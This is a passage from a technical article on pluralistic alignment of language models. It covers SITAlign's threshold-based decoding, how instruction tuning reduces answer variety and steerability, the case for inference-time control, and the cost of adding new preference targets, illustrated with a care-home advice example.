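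*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes thresholds instead. Its method, SITAlign, follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and settle for "good enough" on the rest. For each token it solves

maximise average Q₁ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average Q_i ≥ t_i for every other reward i

where Q_i is the expected final value of reward i after that token and t_i is its threshold. The solution has the same form as a weighted sum:

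π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp([Q₁ + Σ λ_i Q_i] / β)

Each weight λ_i is zero if its threshold is already met and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Setting thresholds is therefore a way of choosing the weights, which the method re-estimates at every token.

In the care-home example, let the independence rewards of A, B and C be 2, 0 and 1.5 and the safety rewards 0, 2 and 1.5. With β = 1, and treating each answer as one token, the rules give these results:

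| Rule | A | B | C | Average independence | Average safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Independence alone | 76% | 6% | 18% | 1.79 | 0.40 |
| Weights of ½ and ½ | 44% | 27% | 29% | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Independence, with safety at least 1 | 40% | 21% | 39% | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The last row meets the threshold, but 40% of users get an answer with a safety reward of 0. The constraint applies to an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safe.

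The researchers chose their harmlessness threshold after finding in experiments that GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses above a certain reward to be harmless. On prompts from a safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of an existing method with weighted rewards. The weighted method was more harmless, though, so the results reflect different trade-offs. A fairer test would adjust the weights until both methods were equally harmless, then compare their helpfulness.

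SITAlign also requires a lot of computation. It considers ten candidates for each token and samples continuations to estimate every reward for each candidate. With two rewards and one continuation for each estimate, a 200-token answer would need 4,000 continuations.

### How instruction tuning limits later steering

Inference-time methods usually start from a model that has already had instruction tuning, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. Sorensen reports that current instruction tuning makes models less pluralistic. They become worse at adapting to subjective judgements and at matching the opinions of populations, and they give the same few answers to questions with many valid ones. Pre-trained models do better on these points but follow instructions poorly.

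The loss of variety limits any method that reweights or selects answers. Suppose a tuned model gives C 97% of the time, A 2% and B 1%, while the original model gave A 50% of the time. For a user whose reward for A is two units higher than for B or C, the RLHF optimum with β = 1 would give A 13% of the time starting from the tuned model and 88% starting from the original. Best-of-4 sampling would find A in 8% of cases with the tuned model and 94% with the original.

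Prompts don't have the same mathematical limit, because they change the distribution the model samples from. A model that gives C by default may still give A reliably when someone asks for it. The loss of steerability is therefore the more relevant finding for prompts. An assistant may obey the instruction "put independence first" but be poor at inferring from a person's past choices what they would want here. Halpern and colleagues also cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

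Sorensen's remedy is Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model further on more than 40 datasets. The model has to infer from context what kind of answers to give and how varied they should be. According to Sorensen, this improves instruction following and several kinds of pluralism at once, and makes models easier to steer without the collapse in variety. A system built on it predicted individuals' subjective judgements better than any other at the time. Spectrum Tuning changes the weights, so it repairs inference-time steering through training.

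### The argument for control at inference time

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, an ICML 2026 position paper, argues that steering at inference should be a central goal of pluralistic alignment. Its reasons are that pluralism involves objectives that often conflict, that a system may trade off some of them but must keep others fixed, and that developers can't retrain a large model for every combination of preferences. The paper therefore proposes that training should produce reusable representations of objectives and safety limits, and that control should happen at deployment.

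Retraining a model for each target is impractical when the targets are individuals' preferences. Five qualities with five levels each make 3,125 possible targets. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues object that earlier methods need more trained models for each added objective or preference. Targets can also change after training, the problem that *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) addresses.

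Separate training is practical for a modest number of groups, however. For one of their four experiments, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned 42 models, one for each combination of six groups and seven base models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With the settings that Liang and colleagues used, LoRA adds about 8.4 million weights to Llama 2 7B. These take up 17 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model itself, so a server could store a thousand such sets in about 17 gigabytes.

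A model trained to read a target doesn't need retraining for each preference either, if it generalises. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about when to set the target than about which family of methods to use. The proposal it supports also relies on training for the reusable parts.

The division between fixed limits and tradeable objectives is more doubtful. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) treats safety requirements as varying between settings, and argues against training a constitution into a model because each change to the constitution requires retraining. So people who agree that some limits must stay fixed can still disagree about which ones. It also matters where a limit is enforced, because one enforced only by the decoder disappears when someone runs the same weights with another decoder. This is a reason to train the most important limits into the model.

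The argument for this control applies mainly to steerable pluralism. Overton pluralism requires no steering, and neither does training a model to match one population's distribution of answers.

### What a new target costs

The table compares what each approach needs when a developer adds one more group or set of values.

| Approach | New data | New training | Extra storage | Cost per query | Who sets the target |
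| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF with a max-min or proportional rule | Comparisons that include the new group | Reward learning and the policy | At most a reward model, for training | One answer | Developer, through the rule and the raters |
| Calibrated set of rewards | Several votes on each pair | A reward model and a policy | One policy | One answer, or one from each policy | Developer sets the menu, and a user or a random draw picks |
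| SFT or DPO model per group | The group's answers or comparisons | One fine-tuning run | An adapter or a full model | One answer | Developer, through the choice of raters |
| Model that reads a target | None if it resembles targets in training | None in that case | A description | A longer prompt | User or operator |
| Prompt alone | None | None | A description | A longer prompt | User or operator |
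| Comparative regression | Scored examples for a new attribute | None | The examples | Several candidates and a scoring call for each attribute | User, through numbers |
| Several rewards in decoding | Comparisons for a new reward | A reward model | A reward model | Scoring at every token, sometimes with many continuations | User or operator, through weights or thresholds |

Changing the balance between values that a system already represents takes much less work than adding a new value. Once a developer has rewards for independence and safety, they can set any balance between the two during decoding by changing one number. If a family cares most about keeping the mother near her church, neither reward measures that, and the developer has to collect comparisons and train another one. Adding the value to a prompt takes only a sentence, but nothing guarantees that the model will weigh it as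 the family does. In RLHF methods that share one policy, adding a group also changes the answers that everyone else gets.

Training still uses less computation overall when a model answers many queries. If fine-tuning an adapter takes as much computation as generating 300,000 answers, the three extra answers that best-of-4 generates per query take more computation than fine-tuning after 100,000 queries.

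The last column matters as much as the costs. When the developer sets the target by choosing raters, users may never learn whose values the model follows, and Ali and colleagues' results suggest that the difference would be too small for most of them to notice. A prompt or a set of weights is easier to see and change, but it gives control to whoever is typing. In the care-home case that is the son or daughter, and a model that follows their values perfectly gives the mother no say in the advice about her own home.
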